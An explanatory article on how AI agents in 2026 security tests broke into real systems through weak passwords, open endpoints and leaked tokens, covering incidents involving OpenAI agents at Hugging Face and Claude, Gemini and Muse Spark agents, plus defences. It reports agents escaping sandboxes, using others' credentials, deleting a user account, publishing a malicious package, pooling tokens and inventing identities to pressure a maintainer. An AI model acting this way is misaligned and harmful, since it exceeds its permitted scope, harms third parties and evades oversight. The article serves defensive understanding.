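# How autonomous AI agents gain unauthorised access: weak passwords, leaked tokens and the security of model-hosting platforms

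## Accounts, tokens and model-hosting platforms

Unauthorised access is the use of a computer system by a person or program without the owner's permission. It often takes little skill, because intruders can guess a password, find a service that doesn't require one, or use an access key that somebody left exposed in public. In 2026, AI agents began to get into real systems in the same ways. An agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps toward a task and is connected to tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or web services. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in one of the company's own security tests entered production systems at Hugging Face, a company that stores and serves AI models and datasets. The agents used accounts, passwords and tokens, which are much older than AI agents.

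### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Before a system acts on a request, it has to establish who is calling (authentication) and what that caller may do (authorisation). Either check can fail without the other. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard for one common kind of token, gives each failure its own response code. A server should return 401 if the token is malformed, expired or revoked, and 403 if the token is valid but lacks the privileges the request needs. This difference is useful to defenders because a run of 403s in a log can mean that somebody holds a working credential and is testing what it can access.

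An endpoint is a web address where a program accepts requests. An unauthenticated endpoint responds without checking who sent the request. This is appropriate for a public web page, but if an endpoint runs whatever code it is sent, anyone who can reach it can run their own code there.

A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quoted by the Digital Government Hub, describes authentication as a process in which a claimant proves possession and control of something bound to an account. Because the system tests possession and infers identity from it, a thief who has the credential passes the same test as its owner. How much harm follows depends on the credential's scope, meaning the actions and data it permits, and on how long it keeps working.

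| Credential | What it proves | Scope | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The caller knows the account's secret | Usually everything the account may do | Until somebody changes it |
| API key | Which project or application is calling | From billing alone up to the full rights of an account | Usually until somebody deletes it |
| Bearer token | The caller holds the string | Whatever the issuer attached to it | Anything from minutes to years |
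| Signed token | The issuer wrote the contents and nobody has altered them | The rights of the account it names, at the services it names | Up to the expiry time inside it, if it has one |

An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. An API key is a string that a developer puts into an application so that it can make such requests. Google Cloud's *Why and when to use API keys* distinguishes these keys, which identify the calling project, from authentication tokens, which identify a user. However, Google Cloud also lets a developer bind a key to an account, and the key then carries that account's identity and permissions as well as a project to bill. Someone who knows only that an API key leaked can therefore tell little about the damage.

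A bearer token is a string that, as Jones and Hardt define it, gives anyone who holds it the same access as any other holder, with no further proof. Hugging Face issues bearer tokens to its users, and its *User access tokens* describes three roles for them. A read token gives access to every repository that its owner can read, including private ones and those of organisations to which the owner belongs. A write token also lets its holder change whatever the owner can change. A fine-grained token covers only the resources that the owner picks, such as a single model. An employee who creates a read token for a weekend experiment may therefore give anyone who obtains it access to the employer's private models, unless the employer's administrators accept only fine-grained tokens.

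A signed token contains a short statement of which account it represents, which service should accept it and when it expires. The issuer uses a secret key to compute a signature over this text. If someone changes the account name, the signature no longer matches and the server rejects the token. But signing does not prevent theft. Many signed tokens are also bearer tokens, so anyone with a stolen copy can use it until it expires. The signing key is far more useful to an attacker than a single token, because whoever has it can create new tokens that the server will accept.

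Much of the important activity on a hosting platform happens under service accounts, which are accounts that programs use. Kubernetes, widely used software for running a cluster (a group of machines managed as one), runs each program in a pod, a wrapper around one or more containers. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains that every pod gets a service account, a default one if nobody chose another, and that the system by default places the account's token inside the pod. When the program presents that token, the cluster's API server checks its signature, its start and expiry times, whether the objects it refers to are still valid, and whether it was meant for this recipient. The default account has almost no permissions, but an administrator can add more by attaching roles to it, which can make an existing token dangerous even though the token itself hasn't changed.

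Standards bodies and software projects both recommend short-lived tokens. Jones and Hardt recommend tokens that last an hour or less. Since version 1.22, Kubernetes has given pods short-lived tokens that it replaces automatically, although administrators can still create ones that never expire, against the project's advice. A one-hour limit is excellent protection when a token sits unnoticed in a public file for weeks, but it is less effective against a program that reads the token and uses it within seconds.

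### Why an agent can use any credential it reads

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and limits, turns some of that text into action. When the model writes a request to fetch a web page or run a command, the harness detects the request, carries it out, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the task is finished or the harness stops it.

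When an agent opens a configuration file, error log, web page or dataset row that contains a password or token, the credential becomes part of the model's input, and the model can copy it into its next request. The service receives a valid credential and has no way to check how the caller obtained it, so the agent can gain access without exploiting a software flaw. OpenAI describes a training run in May 2026 in which an agent, unable to find a file that its task required, searched for it on Hugging Face with a user token that was already publicly exposed. Human intruders also use leaked tokens, but an agent reads a lot of other people's text in its ordinary work and may come across credentials that nobody asked it to find.

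A harness can limit an agent in two ways. It can tell the model not to use credentials it finds, which works as far as the model complies. It can also withhold tools or block network addresses, and these limits hold whatever the model writes, unless the software enforcing them has a flaw. Laboratories rely on the second method when they put agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the code inside it from other systems. OpenAI's research sandboxes gave each run an isolated container with a shell, Python, a browser and the ability to install software packages, and controlled the network separately.

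Useful work tends to require some egress, meaning network traffic that leaves the environment. An agent that writes software, for example, needs packages from the internet. OpenAI therefore routed package requests through an internal copy of the public package stores and let some workloads read web pages through a controlled cache. Each of these services allows only limited access, but it is also software that can contain flaws.

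### One dataset on a hosting platform

A hosting platform stores and serves models and datasets, and may run apps built on them. Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 datasets, according to its *Dataset viewer documentation*. Tracing one dataset through the system shows where the credentials are.

Suppose a researcher uploads a table of product reviews. The researcher's write token authorises the upload, and the platform stores the files in a repository, a folder that keeps every past version of its contents. The platform also processes the files so that visitors can look at the dataset before they download it. According to Hugging Face's *Data Studio*, the dataset's page shows a table that visitors can search and filter, a hundred rows at a time. To make this fast, the platform converts the first five gigabytes of each dataset into Parquet, a file format suited to quick queries, unless the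 files are already in that format.

A machine has to open the researcher's files to do this. Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure* describes the system as it stood before the intrusion, with a queue, workers and a cache. The queue lists jobs such as finding out how the dataset is divided, extracting its first hundred rows and converting the whole dataset. A worker, a machine process that opens uploaded files, takes a job from the queue and does it. The result goes into the cache, a database from which later visitors get their answer at once. A worker has therefore usually opened the file before anyone asks to see it, and uploading a public dataset is enough to trigger this. The uploader also influences how the worker reads the data, because settings in the dataset's description file determine which files the viewer displays.

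The worker needs its own credentials to write to the database and publish the converted files back to the site. Programs commonly receive such secrets as environment variables, which are named values the operating system passes to a program when it starts. In the July intrusion, the worker's environment contained secrets and tokens, according to the company timeline reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The cluster that runs the worker also holds a service-account token in the worker's pod, a store of further secrets, and the credentials its machines use to call the cloud provider. A process that reads a stranger's file can therefore also hold credentials for the company's infrastructure.

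A machine-learning platform must handle many file formats, and some datasets come with code for loading them. If the worker runs that code, or if its own software treats data as instructions, the uploader can act with the worker's credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls AI platforms "uniquely exposed" at this point, which goes a little far, since any site that converts strangers' documents or videos takes a similar risk.

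Hugging Face Spaces are designed to run strangers' code. Each Space is a small app that a user publishes and Hugging Face runs, such as a page where visitors try out a model. Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* says that the app's code is stored in a repository like any other, and that the platform rebuilds and restarts the app each time somebody pushes a change. Owners can give the app secrets, such as a token for another service. Nobody can read these back from the settings page, and a copy of the Space does not include them, but in most Spaces the running app receives them as environment variables.

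Write scope therefore allows more on a Space than on a dataset, because a token that can edit a Space's files can also be used to run a program with internet access. Someone who can change the Space's code can change what the app does with its secrets. The app can also send web requests to outside servers, since the platform allows traffic to three ports (numbered channels for network connections) for web use and blocks the rest.

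### Security tests with the safeguards off

Laboratories have reason to build agents that are good at breaking into systems, because they want to know how dangerous a model is before they release it. The classic test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the contestant must find a hidden string, the flag, in a target system. The organiser puts the flag where only a successful intruder should be able to read it, and the contestant wins by submitting it. The format suits automated testing because scoring is simple and exact. But if the scorer checks only the string, a contestant who found the flag somewhere else gets the same score as one who broke into the target.

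OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face while the company was running a related test, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran the test without its production classifiers, separate programs that stop a released model from pursuing high-risk cyber activity. If a model refuses a task or a classifier stops it, the score measures how well the safeguard works, not what the model can do. The laboratory needs to know what the model can do because someone who later got round the safeguard could use its full ability.

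I think the argument is sound as far as it goes.

It justifies removing the filters on what a model may attempt inside the test, but not monitoring its network traffic less closely. Without the filters, containment depends mostly on the sandbox, which failed in July 2026 when agents exploited a flaw in a service it allowed them to use. OpenAI later concluded that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe.

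### Four steps from entry to action

Intrusions by agents and by people can be described as a sequence of four steps:

1. Find an entry: a login with a weak password, an endpoint that asks for none, or a worker that mishandles an uploaded file.
2. Obtain a credential, either from the system just entered or from some public place where its owner leaked it.
3. Use it to reach more credentials. Security specialists call the resulting progress from one compromised system to others lateral movement.
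4. Act: read private data, change code, start new programs or shut something down.

All four steps appear in Hugging Face's account of the July intrusion, in which a malicious dataset gave access to a worker, then to cloud and cluster credentials, and through them to several internal clusters. Many cases involve fewer steps. A leaked token serves as both entry and credential, and a service that requires no login can take the caller straight from the first step to the last.

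## Weak passwords and services that require no login

An intruder who finds a guessable password, or an endpoint that requires no login, can skip most of those four steps. Both flaws are old and well understood, and most systems have neither. Agents still make them more dangerous, because an intruder who uses agents to check thousands of systems with little effort needs to find only one with either flaw.

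### How cheap attempts find rare mistakes

Suppose that a quick check of a randomly chosen system has a probability p of getting in. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the systems are independent of each other, n checks all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one system in a thousand has the flaw (an assumed value, p = 0.001), the chance that 1,000 checks all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one success. A thousand checks produce one success on average, but some batches of a thousand contain two or three flawed systems and others contain none.

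| Chance that one check succeeds | 10 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

If better habits make a flaw ten times rarer, an intruder who makes ten times as many attempts has almost the same chance of success, as the table shows one row down and one column to the right. The better habits still help because fewer owners have the flaw, but those who still have it are no safer than before.

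The assumption of independence often fails in real systems. A company that sets up a thousand servers from one template may give them all the template's password, so an intruder who tries them gets into either all of them or none. The chance of getting into at least one is then much lower than the formula gives, but a success does much more damage.

In practice, time limits n. A person who spends ten minutes on each of 10,000 checks needs about 1,667 hours, or 42 forty-hour working weeks. If 200 agents work in parallel and each check takes one minute, each agent does 50 checks and the whole job takes 50 minutes. With these assumed figures, each agent is ten times faster than the person, and running 200 at once makes the work another 200 times faster.

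Scanning software has tested addresses and guessed passwords for decades, at far more than one a minute. An agent adds nothing to a uniform check, such as whether a server responds at a given address, and it costs more to run. It helps with the work that used to need a person: making sense of an unfamiliar login page, noticing that an error page displays a password, or working out which of a company's forgotten sites still connects to its database. The ten minutes in the comparison represent work of that kind.

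Many login systems limit guessing by locking an account after a few wrong passwords. This works against repeated guesses at one account, but not against an intruder who tries one common password on many accounts, a technique known as password spraying. Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts and one user in a thousand has chosen a particular common password. One guess per account then opens ten accounts on average, and no account has more than one failed login. A service can also count failures per network address or across all its accounts, which catches a burst of guesses from one machine. But an intruder can work slowly and from many addresses, and if the service tightens the limit, it starts locking out its own users, since everyone in an office may share one address.

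### Anthropic's test agents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began reviewing its own security tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, an agent had entered real systems belonging to three organisations.

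All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told the agents in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where the agents could look for the flag. The agents mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. They found no complex vulnerabilities in those systems. According to Anthropic, basic techniques were enough, including exploiting weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints.

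Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs. Irregular had given the fictional target company a name that matched the web address of a real one. Across the four runs, the agents extracted credentials for the real company's web application and infrastructure and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic's July account mentions vulnerabilities in the real company's infrastructure but does not name them. A longer assessment in September describes the run that Anthropic examined most closely. The agent took about 1,800 actions against its intended target without finding the flag, then searched for anything else under the company's name and found the real company's application. It downloaded all the users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user's account, and it stopped only when the application no longer responded. It also found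 user accounts whose names suggested a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them. If so, several agents had got in through the same weakness, which nobody had fixed.

Claude Mythos 5 got in a different way, by publishing a Python package. In the exercise, it found a fictional company's setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. Anyone can register an unused name there, so the agent published a package under that name, with hidden code in it, for the company's machines to install. To do this it first needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and it took hundreds of actions to get one, including a failed attempt to raise money for a phone number.

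The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security software removed it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package's hidden code sent the scanner's credentials to the agent, which used them to enter the company's live database. In September Anthropic wrote that all 15 systems probably belonged to security vendors who install new packages on purpose. If so, the package reached no ordinary developers, which makes the case milder than the July account implied. However, the scanner ran a stranger's code while holding valuable credentials, the same weakness as a worker that opens uploaded files on a hosting platform.

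An internal research model, which Anthropic did not intend for release, caused the remaining incident. The test environment shut down the target machine after 24 hours, and the agent looked for it elsewhere. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's internet-facing application, a much lower success rate than the one in a thousand assumed earlier. One way in was a debug page, which shows developers the inner state of a program and should never be public. The agent read working credentials on it. Another was SQL injection, a flaw in which an application passes a visitor's input to its database as part of a command. The agent downloaded files, installed a script for remote control and got into cloud accounts. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

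Anthropic could at first contact only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. According to a later passage in the same post, none of the three had. This is not very surprising, because a login with the right password, or a request to an endpoint that accepts all requests, leaves the same trace in a log as normal use. PyPI's defence was the only one known to have reacted, and the agent was already preparing another package when the session ended.

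The July review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's systems. The review had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that included this incident. Anthropic found those runs in August while gathering material for outside investigators. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* dates the disclosure to 9 September.

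This agent had broken its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end the run, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness blocked the command, and seven later attempts to give up also failed. It then explored its surroundings and found an accessible machine belonging to a third party. A file on that machine contained a password that gave the agent administrator rights. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter, and read one person's private information before it used up its budget for the run. The password in the file was the most important weakness, because without it the agent would have had access to the machine but no control over it.

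### Why three in 141,006 is not a rate of misbehaviour

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often Claude breaks into things, because neither number is suitable for calculating that rate.

The rate of one in 47,000 is based on all 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it had any reason to use it. Three of the four known incidents began only after the agent had lost its intended target or failed for hours to get into it. A run in which the agent finds the flag in the first hour is no evidence of what it would have done in the twentieth. A meaningful rate would include only runs in which the internet was open and the intended target was out of reach, but the July post doesn't give that number. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems,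 and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. That isn't a general rate either, because Anthropic designed the exercise to bring out the behaviour. Both rates can be true of the same model because they are calculated from different kinds of runs.

The numerator of three is a count of incidents. The same review found six runs, and counting those instead would double the rate. However, four of the six were repeats of one exercise, in which the same coincidence of names led the agents to the same company, so they are not independent observations. The numerator was also too low, as the January case showed.

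After finding that case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, which does not rule out milder ones. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate more than two thousand times lower than July's, although the models had not changed. The searches establish a minimum of seven runs, in four incidents, in which agents entered systems belonging to others.

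### Gemini, Muse Spark and a shared cause

Google's Gemini did much the same in May 2026. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini entered three companies' systems during a capture-the-flag exercise run by Irregular. As before, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the agent had internet access by mistake. In one case it guessed passwords for a protected system until one worked, so any limit on guesses was too loose to stop it. In the other two, it found credentials in a public repository and logged in with them.

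Google said the model did no damage and stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its systems. The comparison omits the main feature of a bug bounty, which is that the company invites the outsiders and tells them what they may touch.

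Meta had a similar case. Kumari names the model as Muse Spark in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Sabin also mentions breaches by Meta's models but doesn't describe how the models got in.

These cases from several laboratories have a common cause. Irregular built all four of the exercises in which Claude models entered real systems, and a company spokesperson told Sabin that the same security issues lay behind the Gemini incident and those at other laboratories. Much of the apparent pattern across the industry therefore comes from one supplier's mistakes, and the number of laboratories involved is a poor measure of how often agents in general break into systems. Irregular's mistakes explain how the agents reached the internet, but not why the agents could then enter the systems of several unrelated companies, using a guessable password in one case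 and credentials on a public page in another.

In July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked a better-guarded target during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. It submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub. A person had to approve the change, so the agent invented identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer. Kumari reports that, according to Anthropic, the attack did not succeed. One failed attempt proves little about how well such approval works, but the need for approval did force the agent into a slower and more visible approach than logging in.

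### Model servers that answer anyone

AI software has added to the number of services that require no login. Ollama is a free program for running language models on one's own machine. By default, it accepts requests only from that machine, so it does not need a login. If the owner changes one setting to let a colleague or another device connect, Ollama may start accepting requests from anyone on the internet, still without a login.

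In *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS, a research group at the security company SentinelOne, reports a count of such servers made with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, the scans found 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. According to The Hacker News (2026), China had the largest share, at a little over 30%.

The total covers the whole scanning period, so it is not the number of servers open on any one day. Of the hosts counted, 36% appeared exactly once. About 13%, or some 23,000, appeared more than a hundred times each and accounted for 76% of observations, so 23,000 is a better estimate of how many servers stay open for long. If the scans identified hosts by network address, the total may also count some machines more than once, because internet providers often give home connections a new address.

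Other methods give much smaller numbers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* identified 10,600 servers with high confidence. When the researchers sent each server two harmless questions, 1,500 replied to at least one. A reachable server may not reply because it has no model loaded or because something in front of it blocks the request. Anyone quoting a figure for exposed model servers should therefore say whether it counts servers seen over most of a year, servers open at one time, or servers that responded to a question.

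A stranger who finds one of these servers can at least use it for free while the owner pays for the electricity. The risk is greater if the owner has connected the model to internal documents, because the stranger may be able to get the contents just by asking. SentinelLABS considers tools the most serious risk and reports that over 48% of the hosts advertise support for tool calls. However, tool calls have no effect without a harness to carry them out, and an Ollama server may have none attached. The 48% is therefore an upper limit on the share of servers through which a stranger could act on other systems, and the true share could be far lower.

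Closing these servers is slow, partly because it is often unclear who owns them. The study could not assign 16% to 19% of the hosts to a type of network, depending on the method. Many others are on home connections, where no security team monitors them and no cloud provider can switch them off.

### Defences for logins and endpoints

Software that requires a login by default would prevent many of these exposures. Ollama's default settings protect the owner only by restricting network access, so a single change removes the whole defence. If Ollama also required a password or key for every external request, the same change would not let outsiders use the model without one. Developers sometimes switch logins off for testing and forget to switch them back on, so a safer design makes it hard to open a service by accident, for example by refusing outside connections until the owner has set a credential.

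A login protects only the endpoints that check for it. Web applications have many endpoints, and a programmer can forget the check when adding one, or leave in place a debug page that shows credentials to anyone who opens it. Applications are safer when one central component rejects every request without a valid login and programmers have to list the exceptions, though someone still has to review that list.

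Default passwords are a special case of the shared template, because a manufacturer ships every device with the same one. Anyone can find that password in the manual. Manufacturers can instead give each device a different password, or make the device unusable until its owner chooses one. Either change denies intruders a single password that opens thousands of systems. Devices already in use don't benefit unless their owners install an update, and owners who must choose a password often choose a weak one. Software can reject new passwords that appear on a list of common ones, which also makes password spraying less effective.

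A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The user keeps the private key on a device or in a password manager, and the website stores only the public key. At each login, the site sends a new random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature against the public key. No feasible number of guesses will find the private key, however many agents are trying. Each passkey also works only for the web address where the user created it, so a fake login page can't collect anything that the real site would accept. Specialists call such logins phishing-resistant, and hardware security keys offer the same protection.

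But intruders can often bypass a passkey. Many sites let users who have lost their device log in with an old password or an emailed link, so the account is only as safe as that fallback. After login, the site usually gives the browser a bearer token so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. A thief who copies the token doesn't need the passkey. Passkeys are also designed for people. A program that fetches data every night can't touch a fingerprint reader, so it needs another credential, such as an API key or a service-account token.

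All of these measures depend on the owner knowing that the service exists, and even organisations that specialise in dangerous AI can lose track of what they have exposed. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote in August that attackers had systematically probed its public systems in May. They tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident. An inventory of exposed services is meant to find such endpoints before outsiders do. The best way to compile one is to scan all the organisation's addresses from outside and record everything that responds. The scan has to cover every port, because more than a quarter of the Ollama servers that Censys found were not on the program's default port.

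An owner with 10,000 systems can use agents to check them all in 50 minutes, just as an intruder can, and can repeat the check every day. The owner then has the harder job of closing every opening, since an intruder needs only one. An inventory also covers only the addresses that the organisation knows about, so it may miss a test server that an employee rented on a private account. A weekly scan can miss a service that was open for only one afternoon, as many of the servers that SentinelLABS saw only once may have been.

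Gemini got into the two companies' systems, which required a login, by using valid credentials it found in a public repository. A complete inventory and a login on every endpoint would therefore not have kept it out. Passkeys would have helped only if the credentials were people's passwords. If they were keys or tokens that programs use, the owners would have had to find the leak and revoke them before the agent found them.

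## Leaked tokens and accounts that belong to other people

The credentials that Gemini found had leaked through a public repository, where anyone could read them. A leaked token works until somebody revokes it or it expires, which can take years. OpenAI's agents used leaked tokens several times between May and July 2026.

### How working tokens become public

Most leaks begin with a shortcut, such as a developer writing a token straight into a program to try out a service, then publishing the program weeks later. Deleting the token afterwards does not remove it from the code repository, which keeps every earlier version. Researchers often work in notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. If a researcher prints a program's settings to find a fault and they include a token, the notebook saves it with the output, even when the code contains no secrets.

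Paste sites are public pages where people post text, often a long error log they want help with. The log may include a password from the program's configuration. Other people archive these sites, so a copy can survive after the author deletes the original. Anyone who builds a dataset from public code or web pages also copies the tokens in them.

Websites can leak keys even when the developer has followed the usual advice and kept them out of the source code. The developer puts the key in an environment variable, but the tool that builds the site copies its value into the JavaScript code sent to every visitor's browser. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) found that 84% of the exposed keys on websites were in JavaScript. Of the JavaScript exposures, 62% appeared only in the compiled files, so a search of the source code would have missed them.

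A token can also leak without anyone publishing it. According to the security company Aikido, Hugging Face's client software saved users' tokens in files that other users of the same computer, such as a shared university server, could often read. Version 1.16.0 fixed the flaw.

AI tools have added to the supply of leaked credentials. According to *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual report by GitGuardian, which sells software for finding such leaks, 3.2% of the public commits (saved changes to a repository) that developers made with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in 2025 contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Length may explain much of the difference, because from April the Claude Code commits were about twice as long as others, and a longer change has more room for a mistake. By December the two leak rates were about equal.

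GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Some official setup guides for these tools tell users to write the key into the configuration file. Agents also leak credentials in public conversation. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of the AI-agent social network Moltbook, counts 572 strings in the format of an API key, posted by 101 agents, though the format alone doesn't prove that a key works.

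### Why a stranger's use looks like the owner's

When a request arrives with a valid token, the service records it under the token owner's account. The log may also show the network address, the time and the software that made the request. These details often reveal that someone is using a stolen password, because most people log in from a few places at fairly regular hours.

They are less useful for tokens that programs use. The owner's program may run at night on rented cloud machines whose addresses keep changing, and it may make hundreds of requests a minute. An agent with the same token can look much like the owner's program. Whatever the agent creates or deletes appears in the log under the owner's name, so an investigator who starts there will first suspect the owner.

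### How many leaked tokens work at any moment

The supply of usable tokens depends on how many leak and how long they last:

live leaked tokens = leaks per day × average days until revocation

If 100 working tokens leak every day and each stays valid for 90 days on average, 9,000 of them work at any moment. If they last an hour on average, about four do, even though developers leak just as many. The calculation multiplies the number of leaks per day by the average lifetime in days. It is an instance of Little's law, from queueing theory, and holds once leaks and revocations have settled into balance.

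The average needs care, because a few long-lived tokens can dominate it. The table keeps the assumed 100 leaks a day.

| How long the tokens last | Average | Live tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All last 90 days | 90 days | 9,000 |
| All last one hour | 1 hour | About 4 |
| 90% last one hour, 10% last 90 days | About 9 days | About 904 |
| 90% last one hour, 10% last 900 days | About 90 days | About 9,004 |

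In the last row, the service revokes nine out of ten tokens within an hour, but an intruder still has as many to choose from as in the first row. Reporting only the typical time to revocation would make this situation look excellent.

### Measurements of leaks and their duration

GitGuardian scanned 1.94 billion public commits from 2025 on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and counted 28.65 million new secrets, about 78,000 a day. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes the previous year's count as a vendor measurement, not a census. The total depends on which formats the detectors recognise and how the company treats duplicates, and it includes secrets that may never have worked. Using 78,000 in the formula would therefore overstate the number of live tokens on GitHub.

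The reported growth needs similar caution. GitGuardian reports a 34% increase over 2024, but 28.65 million is only about 21% more than the 23.8 million it originally published for that year, so it has presumably revised the earlier figure. It also added 105 detectors in 2025, which would raise the count even if developers leaked no more than before. Public commits grew by 43%. Total leaks rose because people published more code, and the average commit was probably no more likely to contain a secret than before.

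More worryingly, leaked secrets often keep working for years. GitGuardian retests secrets that it previously confirmed as working. In January 2026, 64% of those from 2022 still worked, as did 66% from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. Owners who revoke a leaked secret therefore mostly do so early. A year before, nearly 70% of the 2022 secrets still worked. At that rate of decline, half of the 2022 secrets that worked in January 2026 would still work about eight years later. These percentages cover only secrets that GitGuardian can check with the service that issued them, and a working secret may give access to nothing valuable.

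Demir and colleagues used records from September 2025 to search the landing pages of about ten million websites for credentials to 14 services, including cloud providers, payment companies and OpenAI. They checked each candidate with a harmless request to its issuer. Of roughly two million candidates, 1,748 worked. These appeared on 9,804 websites, because many sites load the same file from another company. The count is a minimum, because the search found 557 types of credential and the researchers tested only those belonging to the 14 services.

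Older records of the same pages showed that the working keys had been public for 12 months on average. This only approximates the average in the formula. The researchers measured how long each key had been exposed so far, so the full durations are longer. But a search on one date is more likely to catch a key that stays up for years than one that disappears in a day, so the sample contains too many long-lived keys. The two errors cancel only if an old key is as likely to disappear tomorrow as a new one. GitGuardian's figures suggest that old keys are less likely to disappear, in which case 12 months is too high for the typical leak, though still a fair description of the keys that an intruder would find.

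The researchers then emailed the owners of the affected sites and any other company that had supplied the file. About half the exposed keys disappeared within two weeks. Many owners had evidently not known about the leak and could fix it quickly once they were told.

GitGuardian's *Hugging Face user access token* gives a rate of 114 occurrences of these tokens per million commits. At that rate, the public commits of 2025 would contain about 221,000 occurrences, but one token can occur many times and the figure includes tokens that no longer work. Lasso Security, a security company, drew attention to exposed Hugging Face tokens in 2023, but its count is now out of date. Hugging Face has since made fine-grained tokens the default and begun scanning uploads for secrets, and owners have had about three years to revoke the tokens in that study.

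### What OpenAI's agents did with leaked credentials

On 13 May 2026, the OpenAI agent looking for a missing file used one leaked Hugging Face token to search for it. Thirteen days later, other agents found six leaked tokens and used them to make changes on the platform. At 20:04 UTC, according to OpenAI, they wrote a file to a repository under one user's account. Eleven minutes later, they asked the platform to create a private dataset under the same account.

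By 20:49 the agents had published a Space that worked as a relay, fetching web pages for them. Five minutes later they used it to search Google for a file they wanted. They also requested access to two restricted benchmark datasets and set up another relay under a second user's account. These are all ordinary actions for an account holder, and none of them required a flaw in Hugging Face's software. OpenAI found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion.

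On 9 July, agents found credentials in an archive of a paste site for an account on the storage service of another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Within 45 minutes they were uploading files to the account, and until 13 July they used it to store attack files, further credentials and responses from the services they were probing. OpenAI has found no sign that they affected anything at Organization 1 beyond that one user's account.

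On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset on the platform. It confirmed that the accounts they belonged to had write access and posted the tokens on a message board that the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. Over the next three days, agents combined leaked user credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its production systems.

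In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) stated that its models had used exposed credentials on four accounts at four services as part of the Hugging Face incident. This count is lower than the 14 tokens because it excludes accounts on Hugging Face itself and the tokens from May, which belong to separate research work. OpenAI added that its models had entered a few more accounts during other evaluations, so four is not the total for the year.

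The agents used one of the four accounts as a relay and staging path, used another for storage, and only read data in the remaining two. The storage account is probably the one from the paste archive. The relay was probably an app that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal says the vulnerability was in the customer's code and its own platform was never compromised. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, notes that Hugging Face revised its description of the incident to make the same point.

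OpenAI introduced the four accounts as cases of exposed credentials, but in its technical report it described the Modal customer's endpoint as requiring no login. An API key for the app circulated on the agents' message board, which may explain why OpenAI called it a case of exposed credentials. OpenAI has not identified the two accounts that its agents only read.

### Pooled credentials and borrowed storage

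Pooling means that one agent puts a credential into a shared store and every agent that reads the store can then use it. The message board worked this way. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the incident with METR. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

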